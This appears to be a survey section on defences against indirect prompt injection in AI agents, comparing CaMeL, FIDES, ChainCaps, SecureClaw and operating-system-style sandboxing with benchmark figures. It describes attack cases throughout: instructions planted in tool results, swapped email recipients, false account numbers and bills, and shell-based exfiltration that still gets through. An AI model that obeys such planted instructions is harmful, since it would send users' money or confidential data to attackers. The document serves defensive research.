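AgentDojo has 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts, with hostile instructions planted in the data that tools return. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) lists CaMeL's published results with GPT-4o as 53.6% of tasks completed and no successful attacks. In the paper's own runs without any defence, GPT-4o completed 83.0% of tasks and 57.7% of attacks succeeded. With attacks present, CaMeL completed slightly more tasks than the undefended agent (54.5% against 50.0%), presumably because a hijacked agent often neglects its user's task.

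CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. *ToolFence* (2026) found it much slower than defences that only add a prompt or a filter.

Some of CaMeL's security comes from agents that don't finish their work. *MetaPermit* (2026) tested CaMeL with the model MiniMax-M2.7 and found that the program usually fetched the data and then stopped before doing what the user had asked. Stopping early blocks an attack, but it also makes the agent less useful.

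Tests with newer models show that planning and policies separately reduce the number of tasks completed. The figures below are for tasks with no attack present. The banking results come from Garby and colleagues, who ran 16 tasks three times each, and the Slack results come from *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026).

| Tasks | Model | CaMeL without policies | CaMeL with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
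| Banking | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Banking | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Slack | Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Slack | Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Slack | GPT-5.4 | 17 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Slack | Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |

CaMeL's planning step seems to lower task completion less for better models. On Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL without policies lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average but by only 13.4 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models don't reduce the losses from policies in the same way, because a policy that forbids paying an account number found in a file will stop any model from paying a bill.

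The policies seem to achieve little in return on AgentDojo, but that benchmark was not built to test policies. In Garby and colleagues' banking tests, five of 622 completed attack runs succeeded without policies, and none of 588 succeeded with them. In 97 of the benchmark's 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call that no sensible program for the task would contain, so planning in advance is enough to stop the attack. An attacker who knew the agent used CaMeL would try a false account number instead.

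AgentDojo also can't show whether CaMeL is better than simpler defences. Bhagwatkar and colleagues had a second model remove suspicious instructions from everything the tools returned. With GPT-4o, this stopped all the attacks, as CaMeL did, and the agent completed 74.1% of tasks, compared with 53.6% for CaMeL. They conclude that the benchmark's attacks are too weak and propose stronger ones. Still, a filter that stopped every known attack may miss the next one, whereas CaMeL's plan stays the same however the attacker words the text. That is a good reason to prefer CaMeL for an agent that can move money.

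### Who writes the rules

The CaMeL paper lists as a limitation that users have to "codify and specify security policies and maintain them" (quoted by Willison). It also warns that people may start to approve every request, a concern Maloyan and Namiot share. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, still finds policies hard to think through.

The maker of an email tool can't write the whole policy, because the right recipients depend on the company, the document and the request. The user may know who the right recipients are but probably doesn't want to write a Python function to specify them. Most of the work therefore falls to whoever deploys the agent, who can allow routine calls in advance and require approval only for unusual ones.

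*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) limits each approval to one exact request, including the recipient, the channel and the version of the document. If a hijacked agent changes an email's recipient after the user approves it, the email won't go out. This doesn't help a user who has approved the wrong address.

Garby and colleagues let the planner grant exceptions by marking particular values as acceptable while it writes the program, before it can see any outside data. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the planner can accept whatever account number the file contains. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies. Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both by replacing the bill with a false one.

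Bob's note would have the same weakness, because the user has told the agent to use whatever address the note contains. CaMeL's published results include a similar false payment, which its designers consider outside the system's scope. An agent can rule out this attack only by refusing to take payment details from files or by checking the account number against a source the attacker can't edit.

Nikolaou and colleagues address a different weakness, which is that CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it. If a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, and the program has no approval step, the agent may do a long investigation before the call to disconnect it fails. A CaMeL program is complete before it runs, so their extension can check every path through it in advance. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives an example of the violation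 and can repair the program. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

### When the plan depends on what the agent finds

A planner that can't read tool results has to predict their form, whereas an ordinary agent can look at what comes back. If a calendar tool returns a list of events, the planner's program must refer to the right fields before the tool runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the results to every tool in their benchmarks, and the CaMeL paper's evaluation had also needed such descriptions.

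Some tasks also require the agent to read data before it can decide what to do. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to complete today's tasks from a to-do app. The planner would need a branch for every kind of task the list might contain. The paper classifies 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as depending on data in this way, including seven of the 16 banking tasks.

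*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to computer screens, which seem an even worse fit because an agent clicking through a website usually looks at each page before choosing the next step. The planner writes one program with loops and branches for the situations it expects, and a quarantined model examines screenshots to report which has occurred. This keeps text on the screen from adding steps to the program, but a page the planner didn't anticipate can still leave the agent stuck. For a request like "find out why the server is slow and fix it", the planner can predict few useful steps.

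### FIDES: labels that follow the data

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES to give the planner more freedom. The planner chooses one tool call at a time, as in an ordinary agent, and can read trusted results. Each piece of data has a label showing whether it is trusted and who may read it. A result that combines data from two sources is trusted only if both sources are, and only people allowed to read both sources may read it. If Alice, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dan another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of the two.

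When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES gives the planner a variable name in its place. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or query a quarantined model about its contents. If the planner's next step depends on those contents, it can request an answer in a restricted form, such as a yes or no on whether any of the user's emails requests a meeting. An attacker can make that answer wrong, but can't fit an instruction into it.

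With Bob's note, the planner would call the email tool with a variable containing the address. A policy can require a trusted recipient and still allow untrusted text in the message. That policy would block this call even if the address were genuine, because the address came from a file that others can edit. If Bob had sent the note by email, the agent could safely reply to the sender's address, which mail servers can authenticate.

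The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that Costa and colleagues' agents completed with GPT-4o and no attacks.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding untrusted text recovers some of the task completion lost to enforcing policies. It didn't help in the travel tasks, where the policies hadn't reduced completion and GPT-4o struggled with the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks against agents that enforced policies.

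However, they had marked as untrusted exactly the fields where AgentDojo places its attacks. A company that labels its own data won't know in advance where an attacker will write. They also left out the restricted answers, which few AgentDojo tasks needed, so these results don't show how well that feature works. The guarantee covers only the data that an agent sends, so an observer may still be able to infer a secret from the order of the agent's calls.

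FIDES requires tool results to carry labels in a metadata field. A label can apply to a whole result or to part of it, which would solve the problem with WebMCP's single warning label, because a shop could mark a stranger's review as untrusted and its own price as trusted. Costa and colleagues added the labels themselves by wrapping the benchmark's tools in extra code. Microsoft has published the FIDES code with a tutorial.

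### ChainCaps: rights that can only shrink

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, start with an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarizes both and emails the summary. Each call is allowed, but together they send confidential salaries to outsiders. ChainCaps gives every value a budget, the set of places it may still go. If a tool *t* turns inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ into an output *y*, then

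*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ),

where *B* is a value's budget and Pass(*t*) is the most that the tool allows its output. Suppose the salaries may go only to the user's screen, and the web figures to the screen or into an email. If the summarizing tool adds no limits of its own, the summary's budget is

{screen} ∩ {screen, email} = {screen},

so ChainCaps blocks the email. However many tools the data passes through, it can't regain a right that one of its sources lacked. An exception requires a signed token that works once, for one particular call.

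The model's context complicates this, because nobody can tell which earlier text influenced a new sentence. ChainCaps therefore treats all earlier text as an influence. Once the model has read the salaries, everything it writes is under the same restrictions as they are, which is safe but often too strict. On a set of difficult but legitimate tasks, ChainCaps raised false alarms in 45% of cases, or 20% when it reset the context's budget between tasks.

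In Bob's case, a budget protects the report by limiting where it can be sent, whatever the note contains. If the report can go only to company addresses, an outside attacker won't receive it, but it could still be sent to a false address inside the company.

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 56 attacks and 26 ordinary tasks with five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1. ChainCaps cut the attack success rate from 25–68% to at most 4.8%, and agents still completed at least 96% of the ordinary tasks. That is a much smaller loss than Maloyan and Namiot measured when they barred all data from moving between servers, although the tasks were different. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used scripts or shell commands, which can move data without ChainCaps detecting it.

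ChainCaps runs between the agent and its MCP servers, so neither needs changes. But each tool needs a manifest that lists where the tool can send or write data and how far its output may travel. Manifest quality mattered more than anything else Jiang and colleagues tested.

| Who wrote the manifests | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100% | 100% |
| People with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
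| People without guidance | 27.3% | 50% |

These percentages may come from as few as 11 attacks, but the gap is very large. Careless manifests made the agent unsafe and much less useful. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 MCP tools up to February 2026. Experts are unlikely to describe all of these tools by hand, and the share that can change something outside the agent had risen from 27% to 65% in 15 months.

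### Treating the agent as an untrusted user

Operating systems run programs that they don't trust. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same approach for agents. The model takes the place of an untrusted user, and the software around it acts as the kernel, the core part of an operating system, which controls what every program may do. Tools are like requests to the kernel, skills are like programs, and the context is like memory.

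They compared this with four popular agents: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NVIDIA's NemoClaw. All four put trusted and untrusted text in the same context, whereas an operating system gives each program its own memory. All four also checked file access with the same privileges as the code that handled outside input, so an attacker who took over that code might get past the checks too.

This approach is the furthest along in practice. NemoClaw runs an existing agent inside a restricted environment, and Docker Sandbox does so for agents in general. Both can confine an agent without help from the makers of its tools. They limit what a misled agent can reach but don't stop it from being misled. An agent allowed to read the report and send email could still send the report to the address in an altered note.

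To set tighter limits, a kernel would need to know which files and network addresses each component requires. The maker of a tool could declare these, since a tool is a program with defined inputs. The maker of a skill would find this much harder because, as Pirch and colleagues point out, the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the rest of the context.

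### What a standard would have to ask for

Each design needs more from a tool's maker than the name, description and input schema that MCP tools already have.

| Design | What the maker of a tool would add | What the agent's operator still decides |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The exact form of the results | Which sources to trust, and the policy for each call |
| Multi-CaMeL | For an agent, separate inputs for instructions and data | The same |
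| FIDES | Labels on results, or on parts of them | Which labels each call requires |
| ChainCaps | Where the tool can send data, and how far its output may travel | Where each source's data may go |
| Operating-system approach | The files and network addresses the tool needs | What to allow |

CaMeL's requirement would be the easiest to standardize. MCP already has optional output schemas for this, and a tool's maker has a reason to provide one, since programmers can use a tool more easily when they know the form of its results.

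The other declarations are claims about safety, so they have the same weakness as MCP's tool annotations. A hostile server could label its own text as trusted, or declare in its manifest that salary data may be sent anywhere. A missing declaration does less harm, because an agent can treat unlabelled text as untrusted, and ChainCaps blocks calls to destinations it doesn't recognize. Jiang and colleagues' software can find careless mistakes in a manifest, but they leave deliberate lies to human review and sandboxes. A standard could require the fields, but someone other than the tool's maker would still have to check their contents.
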